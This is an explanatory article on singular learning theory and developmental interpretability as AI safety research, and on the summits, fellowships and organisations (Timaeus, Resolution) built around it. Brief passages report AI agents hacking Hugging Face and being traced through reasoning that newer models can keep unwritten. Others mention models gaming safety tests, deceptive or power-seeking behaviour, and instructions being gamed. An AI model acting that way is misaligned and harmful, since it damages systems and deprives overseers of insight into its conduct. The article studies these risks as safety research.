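# Summits, fellowships and workshops on the science of deep learning for AI safety

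## The science these programmes teach and why safety researchers want it

The science of deep learning studies how and why neural networks learn what they do, through experiment and theory, rather than how to build better ones. Since 2023, a small group of AI safety researchers has organized summits, courses, fellowships and conference workshops on the subject, partly to recruit mathematicians and physicists. They hope that a better understanding of learning will make AI systems safer. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in a survey of safety research, estimates that the field has only 10 to 50 full-time researchers.

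### Training, loss and generalization

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The largest networks have trillions, according to *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to bring mathematicians into the field. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its examples. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The usual training procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, works out which way to nudge each weight to reduce the loss, and nudges the weights that way.

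Generalization is how a trained network behaves on inputs it did not train on. Low training loss is weak evidence of how well a network generalizes, because large networks can reach zero training error even when the labels are random. Yet when trained on real data, they usually do well on new examples from the same source. This is hard to explain with classical statistics, under which a model with too many parameters should overfit.

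Inputs unlike anything in training are even harder. Levine gives the standard example of a game-playing agent that was supposed to fetch a coin. The coin was at the far right of every training level, and the agent learned to move right instead of to fetch the coin. This became clear once the coin was somewhere else.

Training dynamics are the changes in a network's weights, internal structure and behaviour over the course of training. These changes can be abrupt. In deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices, the loss can stay nearly flat for long periods and then drop each time the network learns another pattern in the data, starting with the strongest. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such behaviour is ready to be explained by a theory modelled on mechanics in physics. Experimenters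 can record every weight, gradient and loss value, so the obstacle is the complexity of what they record. Simon, Kunin and colleagues list safety among their reasons for wanting a theory, since it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

### From training data to behaviour

AI safety researchers have a more specific reason for wanting such a theory, which the position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) sets out. Four of its eight authors worked at Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies one such theory to AI safety. The paper starts from alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. Developers try to align a language model by choosing its training data rather than by writing their intentions into it line by line. They train it on examples of good answers, on human judgments about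 which of two answers is better, or against a written set of principles. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk to safety researchers, Hoogland (2025) said that every alignment technique in practical use is an ordinary deep learning technique with different data.

The data then shape the network's internal structure. A network starts as random numbers and develops working parts during training, and researchers have traced some of those parts to patterns in the data. Small language models first learn which token tends to follow which, then longer phrases, and later how to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. This part of the argument has decent support, mostly from small models and from cases simple enough to solve mathematically.

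A network's internal structure, in turn, determines how it generalizes. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, as "move right" and "go to the coin" do, and so behave differently on new inputs. No test drawn from the same source as the training data will distinguish them. If so, a good test score is weak evidence of safety, and developers who align a model by choosing its data need a theory that links the data to behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

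The link from structure to generalization is the least established step. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call it their position and concede that the connection "remains to be mathematically clarified". The link is hard to deny in principle, because a network's internals determine its behaviour on any input. But nobody can yet examine the parts inside a large model and reliably predict what it will do on inputs far from its training data. Levine writes that, for now, researchers find out which way a network extrapolates after the fact.

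Empirical methods have carried AI development this far, which raises the question of whether theory is necessary. The position paper uses the history of steam engines to argue that it is, and Hoogland's talk covers that history in more detail. A boiler exploded on a steam packet at Norwich in 1817 and killed ten people, Parliament set up a committee, and thermodynamics eventually followed. But the story also supports empirical methods, because the committee made practical recommendations (wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests), and engineers had them decades before they had the theory.

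The state of current practice is a better argument for theory. Levine notes that when AI agents hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators relied on the agents' own written reasoning to find out how they did it, and that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. However, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the level of understanding safety requires may prove intractable.

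### Singular learning theory

This community has bet most heavily on singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. SLT describes an idealized Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of a model's weights instead of choosing one. The initial probabilities are called the prior. As examples come in, the learner shifts probability towards the settings that predicted them well, and the updated probabilities are called the posterior.

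Statisticians have long understood this process for regular models, in which any change to the parameters changes the predictions. Neural networks don't meet this condition. For example, if a neuron never fires, it outputs zero for every input, so the weights leading out of it can take any value without affecting the predictions. A regular model has a single best setting of its parameters, while the best settings of such a network form lines and surfaces, some of which cross. Models like this are called singular, and the freedom to change their parameters without changing the function is called degeneracy.

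Watanabe's central result concerns the free energy. This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over all its weight settings, gave to the data, so a lower free energy means better prediction. For n examples,

F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded

where L is the average loss per example at the best setting and the logarithms are natural. The number λ is the learning coefficient, and m, its multiplicity, is a whole number of at least 1. The first term is the cost of errors. The terms in λ and m are a penalty for complexity.

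The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weight settings shrinks as the definition of "nearly optimal" tightens. The share of all weight settings with a loss within ε of the best shrinks in proportion to ε to the power λ, multiplied by log(1/ε) to the power m − 1, as ε approaches zero. When λ is small, the share shrinks slowly, so nearly optimal settings are plentiful.

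Suppose two models each have two parameters, w₁ and w₂, that range from −1 to 1, and n is 10,000. In the first model, the excess loss (the loss above its minimum) is w₁² + w₂². The parameter settings whose excess loss is at most ε fill a disc of area πε, so λ and m are both 1, and the penalty is log 10,000, about 9.2. This is the regular case, in which λ is always half the number of parameters.

In the second model the excess loss is w₁²w₂². It is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the best settings form a cross and the nearly best ones lie close to it. Here λ is 1/2 and m is 2. Half of log n (9.2) is 4.6, and subtracting log log n (2.2) gives a penalty of about 2.4.

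The gap comes from the difference in area. At a tolerance of 0.0001, which is 1/n, the disc covers about 0.008 per cent of the square of possible settings. The region around the cross covers about 5.6 per cent, some 700 times as much. The negative logarithms of those shares are 9.5 and 2.9, within half a unit of the penalties from the formula, and the bounded remainder accounts for the difference. So the penalty is roughly the negative logarithm of the probability that a setting chosen at random is a good one.

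Both models have two parameters, so a penalty based on parameter count would treat them equally. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) makes a similar point about compression, showing that a singular model can be far more compressible than its parameter count suggests. The coefficient also governs generalization. If the model can represent the truth exactly, a Bayesian learner's expected excess error on fresh data from the same source is close to λ/n, so the second model has half the excess error of the first. This helps explain why enormous networks need not overfit.

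The same formula applies separately to each region of weight settings, using that region's own loss and coefficient. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defined such a coefficient, the LLC, for the neighbourhood of a single solution, and researchers estimate it by sampling weights near the ones that training reached. Regions with lower free energy get more of the posterior's probability. For example, an accurate, complicated solution might have a loss 0.01 lower per example than a crude, simple one, but a coefficient 5 higher. With fewer than about 4,200 examples, the crude solution has the lower free energy and most of the probability. With more, the accurate one does. SLT calls this shift a phase transition, and most of it happens within several hundred examples.

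Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use this calculation to raise a safety concern. The crude solution could be a shortcut that satisfies most of the training examples, and the accurate one could be the behaviour the developers wanted. A learner with a finite number of examples may then favour the shortcut, even if the intended behaviour is the unique best answer given the data.

All of this mathematics describes Bayesian learners, but developers train large networks with SGD. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who co-wrote the position paper, said in a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 31) that the step from the posterior to SGD has no rigorous justification, and that researchers can only make the prediction and then check whether it holds.

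Some results have been encouraging. In one experiment reported in the position paper, transformers (the architecture behind current language models) learned to do linear regression from examples in their input. SGD first moved toward a general solution with a lower estimated LLC, then toward a more complex one that relied on memorization. Murfet also described language models of about three million parameters that trained in four or five stages, most of them hard to see in the loss curve alone. He added that nobody knew whether this held for very large models. Levine reports that researchers have since used related estimators to find tens of thousands of candidate structures inside a billion-parameter language model, though they have only begun to validate the method.

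Even a proof that SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner would not give safety researchers everything they want. The λ/n result covers new data from the same source as the training data, but they worry about data that differs from it. Hoogland proposes to start with small changes in the data and work up to larger ones, as a physicist expands a function term by term, hoping that a few terms will be enough. So far this is only a research plan. Levine points out that the theory also doesn't guarantee that the simplest solution is the one the developers intended.

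Another candidate besides SLT is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a different branch of learning theory. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends it to the question of how many imperfect stand-ins for the intended goal a learner must see before it does well on the rest.

### Developmental interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network is doing inside. Developmental interpretability uses SLT, among other tools, to study how a network's internal structure forms during training. *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) describes the aim as building tools to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. The agenda's first outline, *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, marked the end of a 2023 summit that brought SLT and alignment researchers together.

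The analogy is with embryology. A biologist can follow a zebrafish embryo through the moments when its cells commit to becoming one tissue or another, and there are far fewer of these moments than kinds of finished cell. If networks develop in a similar way, a researcher could concentrate on the transitions and skip most of the rest. *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, used the LLC to divide a language model's training into stages, and matched the stages to changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure.

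The inverse idea, patterning, is to choose training data that will produce the internal structure one wants. *Patterning* (2026) describes experiments in which changing a small language model's training data promoted or stunted the growth of particular internal structures. Its proposed uses in alignment, such as steering a model away from gaming its instructions, are much more speculative.

### Why geometers and physicists take an interest

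Algebraic geometers already knew the learning coefficient as the real log canonical threshold. They compute it using resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964, which guarantees a change of coordinates that turns a complicated loss into a product of powers of single variables. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) gives the rule for calculating the coefficient in these coordinates. If a variable appears in the loss to the power 2k, and the change of coordinates scales volume by that variable to the power h, the variable's score is (h + 1)/(2k). The lowest score is λ, and m is the number of variables with that score.

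The loss w₁²w₂² is already in the right form. Both variables have k = 1 and h = 0, so both score 1/2, which makes λ 1/2 and m 2. The regular loss w₁² + w₂² first needs a change of coordinates. Substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns it into u²(1 + v²), where the factor in brackets doesn't affect λ because it is never zero. The change of coordinates stretches areas by a factor of |u|, so h is 1 and λ is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches the result from the disc.

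For anything like a real network, the same exercise can take years. Murfet recalled that much of the early theory advanced at the rate of one doctoral student per model. This gives geometers a supply of unsolved problems with a practical use. Murfet himself came to the subject as an algebraic geometer. He opened Watanabe's textbook, decided that geometry could not possibly be that useful to statistics, shut it, and came back later. He initially said no when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later a co-author, asked whether SLT had any bearing on alignment.

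Physicists will recognise their own subject here in different notation. Watanabe's 2024 review, written for theoretical physicists interested in AI, translates the terms. The random data correspond to the random interactions in a disordered magnet, the total loss to the energy, and the posterior to the state of thermal equilibrium, while free energy has the same name in both subjects. Gradient descent with random noise is the Langevin equation, which physicists use to describe a particle jostled by heat. In both subjects, a system's state depends on a tradeoff, between energy and entropy in a gas and between loss and complexity in a learner, and the system can jump to another state when the balance shifts.

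The dictionary does not show that SGD reaches equilibrium, which is the gap between SGD and the Bayesian learner restated in terms of physics. Watanabe does, however, connect the mathematics to alignment. In a singular model the weights have no fixed roles, so an engineer cannot inspect them to check whether the model has learned what its designer intended. The posterior's jumps also make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong.

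### Summits, fellowships and conference workshops

A summit lasts a few days or weeks and requires little of participants beyond attendance, so it suits people from two fields who have not yet worked together. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, took a week off in the summer of 2023 to hear lectures on SLT out of curiosity. Some later meetings were unconferences, at which participants propose and lead the sessions. A summit can produce a research agenda, but it cannot do much to teach a geometer how to run an experiment, and most participants return to their existing jobs afterwards.

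Fellowship organizers select a small number of people, place them with mentors for weeks or months, and expect a piece of research at the end. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, pairs newcomers with mentors for a first project, in groups called streams that are each run by a mentor or team. Nothing else in the field gives beginners sustained supervision, or gives employers several months of evidence about how somebody works. Fellowships are small because a mentor can look after only a few people at a time. Intensive courses, such as the month-long Iliad Intensive for mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists, fall between summits and fellowships. They can take in a class, but they teach existing material more than they supervise new research.

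Summits and fellowships choose their own participants, and a community that talks only to people it has invited may not find out when it is wrong. Conference workshops are the most readily available remedy. A workshop is a one-day meeting alongside a large machine-learning conference, with its own call for papers, and anyone at the conference can submit work or attend and raise objections. Simon and colleagues, most of whom work in university departments, invite safety and interpretability researchers to work with deep learning theorists, and workshops let the two groups do so without joining each other's institutions. Workshop reviewers apply a lighter standard than those at the main conference, so acceptance shows that outsiders found a paper worth discussing, but not necessarily that they believed it.

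## The 2023 Berkeley summit and the meetings that followed

Before 2023, singular learning theory (SLT) and AI alignment had almost nothing to do with each other. SLT researchers were Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, mostly in Japan. Alignment researchers had their own forums and vocabulary, and little use for algebraic geometry. A summit in Berkeley brought the two groups together in June 2023. It originated with an email that the recipient ignored.

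### How SLT reached alignment researchers

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics, sent the email to Daniel Murfet. Murfet told the story to Filan the following year in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Murfet had spent decades on algebraic geometry, some of it connected with string theory, and then several years on linear logic. He followed deep learning as a spectator until his view of it was changed by AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and an early paper by Hestness and colleagues on scaling laws, the regular patterns by which networks improve with more data. He decided that there was some deep science to do here and looked for a way to approach it with the mathematics he already knew. When Gietelink Oldenziel contacted him, he was in Melbourne, working through Watanabe's book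 with a few students.

Murfet says he missed the first email because he doesn't get to everything in his inbox, but Gietelink Oldenziel persisted. Murfet first answered that SLT was no use for alignment, because the alignment research that made sense to him as a mathematician, by people such as Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, seemed a long way from statistics.

He changed his mind partly to be consistent. He had read Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, on the problem of controlling intelligent machines, and had thought it serious but not pressing, because AI didn't work. He later came to believe that AI would work, but didn't connect this belief to the control problem until Gietelink Oldenziel's questions made him do so.

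The other reason was that AI threatened to undercut Murfet's motive for doing mathematics. He saw it as a collective human effort to understand the world, to which he might contribute a result some decades before anybody else would have. If a machine will soon produce the same result in 20 seconds for five cents, there is much less point in spending a career on it. Murfet also credits conversations with Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, a former master's student who cared more about alignment than anyone else he knew well. By the middle of 2023, Murfet had sketched how SLT's phase transitions might explain how structure develops in networks, by analogy with developmental biology.

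This is only Murfet's recollection, and he said that he couldn't really speak for the alignment side. On that side, Filan recalls Jesse Hoogland telling him at an effective altruism conference that he was interested in a weird mathematical theory. Filan told him to follow his dreams, and some time in 2023 it seemed to Filan that everybody was talking about the theory. Still, if Murfet's account is right, Murfet, the most important recruit, was not recruited by any event. A stubborn correspondent, a student he trusted and the progress of AI had mostly persuaded him before the summit opened.

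### The summit in Berkeley

The summit began on 19 June 2023 with a week of online lectures. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) invited anyone to register for free and watch the tutorials live from the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute in Berkeley. Shaowei Lin was one of the few people outside Japan with a doctorate in singular learning theory (SLT). The organizers designed the week for people with the equivalent of an undergraduate degree in computer science, mathematics or physics. They promised lectures on thermodynamics, catastrophe theory, algebraic geometry and SLT, sessions on experiments, and introductions to alignment and to mechanistic interpretability (the study of the mechanisms inside a trained network). This was a lot to cover in five days, but the aim was to familiarize people with the subject.

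The second week was in person. The organizers advertised it for 24 June to 2 July at the Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley, while Lin gave 1 July as the last day. Lin's notice lists the Rose Garden Inn as the venue in its summary, but further down it lists a house called Atlantis, at 2401 Piedmont Avenue. Participants may have slept at one and met at the other, since the organizers also offered limited accommodation.

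That week's main subject was the geometry behind a toy model of superposition, a very small network that Anthropic researchers had built to study how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. The model suited a first meeting because interpretability researchers already knew it, its solutions change abruptly during training, and it is small enough for a geometer to work out by hand where the important points of the loss landscape are. Participants could also experiment at a weekend hackathon on new tools based on SLT.

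Watanabe gave the keynote, explaining that phase transitions dominate learning in machines such as neural networks. The other speakers included Murfet, Lin, Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland and Susan Wei, a statistician at the University of Melbourne. Hoogland was then a research assistant in David Krueger's AI safety lab at Cambridge. So the programme mixed the two communities, though several speakers had been talking to each other for some time.

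The organizers recorded more than 20 hours of lectures, which later served as preparation for the Oxford conference and as an introduction for newcomers. Filan watched the lectures and asked what he called basic questions, but skipped the in-person week, which he later called "the fun bit". He later interviewed both Murfet and Hoogland, which brought the theory to many more people than could have attended in person.

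A paper on the same toy model followed later in 2023, written by Murfet, Wei, two of Melbourne's doctoral students (Zhongtian Chen and Edmund Lau) and Jake Mendel, an independent AI safety researcher. They worked out the critical points of a special case in detail and found that the local learning coefficient detects the transitions between them. This was roughly the kind of collaboration between a geometer, a statistician and a safety researcher that the organizers were hoping for, although work on the paper may well have begun before the summit.

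### The agenda of July 2023

In July the organizers published their outline of developmental interpretability. They wanted to center the study of a network on the phase transitions in its training, partly because transitions should be easy to find. In physics, measurable quantities change sharply at a transition, and large-scale order appears. Physicists also sort transitions into classes that hold across very different materials. The organizers hoped that networks would have something similar, so that understanding one network would tell a researcher roughly what to expect in the next. They compared this to biology, which depends on the organs of every mouse fitting together in the same way, even though each mouse is different.

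Hoogland gave another reason in an interview shortly after the summit. When iron cools through a critical temperature, it becomes a magnet, and a tiny push at that moment decides which way its north pole will point. A network might be just as sensitive while it is forming a capability or a value, so developers who knew when to act could have unusual control. Hoogland called applying this idea to deceptive behaviour speculative.

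The outline acknowledged what could go wrong. In SLT, phase transitions happen to a posterior as the number of examples grows. A training run is instead a single point moving across the loss landscape, and physicists don't speak of a phase transition in a single particle. The organizers conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training were SLT transitions anyway, because the same landscape shapes both processes, but they had checked this by hand only in the toy model. They also worried that a single transition might involve too much of the network at once to be interpretable. They had some evidence against this, such as experiments in which networks learned well with training restricted to a tiny subspace of their weights. They gave themselves about six months to find out whether the idea was viable, and proposed to measure progress in papers.

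### Amsterdam, Melbourne and Oxford

The three meetings that autumn had different audiences, and Amsterdam's was the most conventionally academic. According to its web page, *Machine learning, singularity theory and phase transitions* (2023), the Amsterdam workshop ran from 18 to 21 September at the University of Amsterdam, for people from machine learning, statistics and singularity theory. The first day's talks gave background from each discipline. The rest of the workshop covered a new paper on the theory and practice of estimating the learning coefficient, along with unfinished work on other networks.

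The organizers did not mention alignment in the workshop's description. They mentioned developmental interpretability once, near the end, and warned that there would only be time to touch on it. A geometer could therefore attend to learn about singularities without ever forming a view on AI risk. This makes it easier for academics to attend, but it also makes their attendance weak evidence of any interest in safety.

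Of the Amsterdam mathematicians, Simon Pepin Lehalleur, then a postdoctoral researcher at the university, went furthest with the subject. The workshop's page is on his website, so he was probably one of its hosts and already interested. By 2024 he was working with Murfet and Chen on jet schemes, a more dynamical way of looking at the geometry that SLT needs. Murfet wanted an alternative to resolution of singularities because it is hard to get intuition from that method, and hoped jet schemes would give other geometers a way into the subject. In 2025 Pepin Lehalleur was first author on *You Are What You Eat*.

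The future founders of Timaeus ran a two-day hackathon in Melbourne in early October with two local groups, AI Safety Melbourne and Responsible AI Development. Independent and junior researchers could show work in progress at an online demo day in November.

One result came from two days of work by Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob, who measured learning coefficients in small networks that were learning modular addition. Such networks can show grokking, in which a network memorizes its examples first and finds the general rule much later. Panickssery and Vaintrob varied the size of the task the network had to memorize. Hoogland told Filan, in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, that the learning coefficient tracked this size very cleanly. Panickssery and Vaintrob published the result in a blog post, without peer review, but Hoogland was still citing it a year later as one of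 several signs that the coefficient measures memorization.

The Oxford conference was the longest of these meetings, at a week, and it filled up. *Apply for the 2023 Developmental Interpretability Conference!* (Van Wingerden, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) offered free places at Wytham Abbey from 5 to 12 November, with lodging, food and transport from Oxford provided by the venue. Participants had to pay for their own travel to Oxford, but the organizers said they would see what they could do for anyone who could not otherwise come because of the cost. People who doubted the arguments for AI risk were welcome "on their own terms".

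Timaeus reported in its February 2024 progress report, *Timaeus's First Four Months*, that the academics who came were from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. A two-day programme followed to introduce senior researchers to long-term open problems. At least some participants were logicians, since Murfet remembers talking to specialists in linear logic there. Those conversations led to the best-documented idea from any of the autumn meetings.

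The idea concerned an argument among alignment researchers about which solutions training tends to favour. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger had reasoned about idealized learners that favour programs with short descriptions, and found some worrying possibilities. Critics such as Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope thought others had taken this reasoning too literally, since nobody had shown that SGD also favours such programs.

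At Wytham, Murfet and his student Will Troiani realized that even an ideal Bayesian learner prefers programs that can tolerate errors, not just short ones. If a program works only when n parameters all stay close to exact values, its learning coefficient is n/2, so a low coefficient means a short program. But if the machine sometimes makes errors in running the program, a low coefficient no longer always means a short program, because the learner also favours programs that still work despite those errors.

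Murfet says that this is provable for Turing machines, in a slightly exotic setting. Whether it also holds for neural networks is uncertain. He suggests that backup heads, components of a language model that compensate when another component fails, may be an example of the same preference, but he calls this speculation. If he is right, arguments that treat "simple" as "short" need revising, including some of the more alarming ones. By February 2024 Timaeus had made the subject, which it called "geometry of program synthesis", one of its three research priorities. It hoped the work would improve understanding of goal-directed and power-seeking behaviour.

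### The founding of Timaeus and its outreach

The founders announced Timaeus in late October 2023, between the Melbourne and Oxford meetings. They had been planning it since June. Murfet became research director and kept his post at Melbourne. Hoogland, a former MATS fellow, became executive director. Stan van Wingerden, previously chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm, ran operations and finance, and Gietelink Oldenziel took on strategy and outreach. Hoogland and van Wingerden both had master's degrees in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam.

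The money came from a $142,000 grant through Manifund, a charitable funding platform, led mainly by Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Hubinger had supervised Hoogland at MATS and was one of Timaeus's two advisers. Timaeus said it could use another $500,000 and hoped to raise between $1 million and $5 million in spring 2024 if the research worked out.

AI safety had plenty of keen young people but too few senior researchers to supervise them. The founders didn't think there was time to wait for the young people to grow into that role, so their outreach strategy was to bring in established scientists by giving mathematicians, physicists and biologists concrete projects close to what they already knew. They also intended to pilot a graduate course at Melbourne in late 2024, "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety", modelled on the methods courses that physics students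 take.

The first list of collaborators, which has 13 names, is a fair measure of how far ties to academia extended. Calin Lazaroiu was a mathematical physicist with posts in Madrid and Bucharest, Tom Burns a neuroscientist at Brown, and Pepin Lehalleur a mathematician in Amsterdam. But six of the 13 were Susan Wei and five doctoral students at the University of Melbourne, where Murfet taught, and most of the others were already doing AI safety research. The list had few of the senior scientists whom Timaeus most wanted, and four months later Timaeus still named them first among the things it lacked.

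Outreach to other AI researchers was easier. By February 2024 members of Timaeus had given talks at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, at several safety organizations, and at Carnegie Mellon, Monash and Melbourne universities. Hoogland told Filan that he also approached researchers individually, after looking for a question in their agenda that SLT might help to answer. Timaeus wanted to eventually hand techniques over to AI laboratories and policymakers. It also helped organize larger events, including the first Australian AI Safety Forum and ILIAD, a conference for several theoretical approaches to alignment.

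By then, Murfet and his students did most of the theory, while Timaeus trained models, ran experiments and tried to scale the tools up. In its first progress report, Timaeus credited this collaboration with four papers, though it noted that two were mostly or entirely complete before Timaeus launched. The papers showed that the local learning coefficient could be estimated accurately in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, but the largest transformer tested had only three million.

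A year later, Timaeus reported much bigger figures in *Timaeus in 2024*, with a team of eight and about $2.5 million for 2025. It also said that its methods now worked on models with billions of parameters. Its researchers had feared that larger models would need impractically many random samples to give a reliable estimate, but a few hundred were often enough. This removed an engineering obstacle but did not show that the estimates are useful for safety, a distinction Timaeus also made.

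Two projects with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, were meant to supply some of that evidence. One was about whether SLT could be used to distinguish a model that has memorized the answers to a safety test from one that has learned something general. The other was about how far a model can be compressed, because its weights are easier to steal when the file is smaller.

### Murfet's move, and what became of Timaeus

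Murfet left the University of Melbourne in early 2025 to work at Timaeus full time. The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, an interview with him and Hoogland later that year, introduced him as having given up a tenured professorship to do so. He had been moving towards alignment for some years before he left, and most of his research was already about it. Tenure is hard to get back, so his decision is still stronger evidence of commitment than attending a free workshop, which many academics will do without being close to leaving their jobs.

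Nobody else in the early group gave up as much. Hoogland and van Wingerden had left physics for business before they came to AI safety. Zach Furman went from independent safety research to Timaeus, and Mendel went to Apollo Research, another safety organization. Pepin Lehalleur, Lazaroiu and Burns held academic posts when they began their collaborations. So the 2023 meetings are weaker evidence that many mathematicians and physicists will change careers than that they will work on alignment questions.

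Timaeus was a separate organization only briefly. In June 2026, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that Timaeus's researchers had joined members of AISI's Alignment Team to form a nonprofit called Sequent. It soon changed its name to Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads its research, and the founding team includes Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, with its main office in Berkeley.

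In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it the funder's biggest grant yet for technical AI safety (Pirate Wires, 2026). The whole process took six weeks. Timaeus had started less than three years earlier with less than a thousandth of that amount.

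Resolution includes several research programmes, so this is not a verdict on SLT alone. Its founders say SLT might show when to intervene in a model's training, but not what behaviour to aim for. For that, they look to scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The new organization, Resolution, has also moved away from part of the original strategy. It wants experienced researchers and does not currently plan to take on people who still need substantial mentoring. This leaves a large gap for others to fill, because the community grew through summer lectures, hackathons and doctoral students. Resolution's founders concede that the change could hurt newcomers, since Resolution will be competing for the same senior people who might have taught them. They say they are talking to organizations that focus on training.

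### Are phase transitions the right target?

When it launched, Timaeus said the strongest criticism of developmental interpretability was that, although phase transitions do occur in training, nobody knew how common they were or whether they made a good target for alignment research. If most of the important structure in a network forms gradually, a researcher who looks only at the transitions will miss it.

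One reader thought that even this conceded too much, and asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions exist outside toy models. Many researchers use the term for any loss curve that is flat, then steep, then flat again, whereas a physicist would mean that the system jumps between two competing solutions. Such a curve can also arise without a jump, when a mechanism has two parts and neither is useful without the other. Each part improves slowly while the other is weak, and both improve quickly once they begin to work.

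A co-author of the toy-model paper replied by separating two kinds of transition. In a dynamical transition, a training run moves from the neighbourhood of one critical point of the loss, A, to that of another, B. In a Bayesian transition, the posterior moves from A to B as the number of examples grows. SLT gives a way to check whether a Bayesian transition stands behind a dynamical one. Ignoring the smaller terms in the free energy, the posterior prefers B when

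n(L_A − L_B) > (λ_B − λ_A) log n

where L is the loss and λ the local learning coefficient at each point. Suppose B has the lower loss. If it also has the lower coefficient, the inequality holds for any number of examples, so the posterior never has a reason to prefer A and there is no transition. If B has the higher coefficient, the posterior switches to B once n is large enough, as it does from a crude solution to an accurate one. A researcher can therefore estimate the two coefficients and compare them.

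This is a good answer to the complaint about definitions because it makes a loose term measurable, but it doesn't show how common the transitions are. The co-author accepted that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in networks larger than toy models, though he was reasonably confident that they exist.

Evidence from the next few months changed the claim somewhat. The hidden stages that researchers at Timaeus and Melbourne found in small transformers were consistent with Bayesian transitions, but they weren't necessarily fast when measured in training steps. So Timaeus began to call them "developmental stages", as biologists do. It also said it did not expect all structure to form this way, only enough to make the approach viable.

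The new name is more accurate, but it weakens one of the arguments for safety, which another reader of the July agenda had made better than the agenda itself. A network changes slowly between transitions, so observers can see where its behaviour is going and have time to react. Extrapolation fails at the transitions, so those are the moments to look for. This argument depends on the transitions being sudden. A stage that takes up a large part of training may still be a useful unit for understanding a network, but it is less likely to surprise observers.

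Large models are the hardest case, and Murfet left the question open for them. When Filan suggested that their loss curves go down smoothly, Murfet replied that a smooth curve can hide a lot, as it had in the small language model. In 2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody expects to see hundreds of clear step changes in a large model, and that researchers would need more sensitive tools to find structure in a process that looks so uniform. By then the research programme had broadened beyond its original focus on phase transitions, and Timaeus was also using SLT to study finished models, which doesn't depend on such transitions.

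Vanessa Kosoy, who works on her own mathematical theory of alignment, reached a similar conclusion, though she was more sympathetic to the agenda. In a review, she called it one of the most interesting in the field because it tries to understand deep learning directly and combines theory with experiment. But she wasn't convinced that it should centre on phase transitions. SLT might explain why networks generalize whether or not they go through transitions, and she thought explaining generalization was important enough to be the main focus.

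She also wanted a closer look at how transitions in SGD differ from transitions in the posterior, and thought SLT was missing key pieces. If somebody found them, she wrote, SLT would become the theory for understanding deep learning, and maybe learning in general. The July agenda's answer, that one loss landscape shapes both kinds of transition, is a reason to expect some relation between them but doesn't specify what it is.

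The research has gone the way she wanted on her main point, though her review may not have influenced it. In February 2024 Timaeus announced a programme on "structural generalization", which asks how a model's internal structures affect its predictions when the inputs change. Its researchers said this would need new theory, unlike developmental interpretability, which had been mostly experimental.

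### Could the outreach speed up AI?

A better theory of deep learning would help anyone who does deep learning, including people trying to make AI more powerful. If it helped those people more than it helped safety researchers, safety researchers would do better not to work on it. Filan put this objection to Murfet, who said he had discussed it at length with colleagues and remained very uncertain. He added that theory is especially hard to judge in advance, because one breakthrough can make many things possible at once.

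According to Murfet, how much theory adds to the danger from AI depends on what is holding AI back. If current methods will reach dangerous capabilities without further deep insight, theory adds little to the danger. If progress will stall until somebody understands learning better, SLT could be what restarts it. Filan pointed out that the same question applies to alignment. The case for theory is strongest if alignment needs it and capabilities don't, and weakest if capabilities need it and alignment doesn't.

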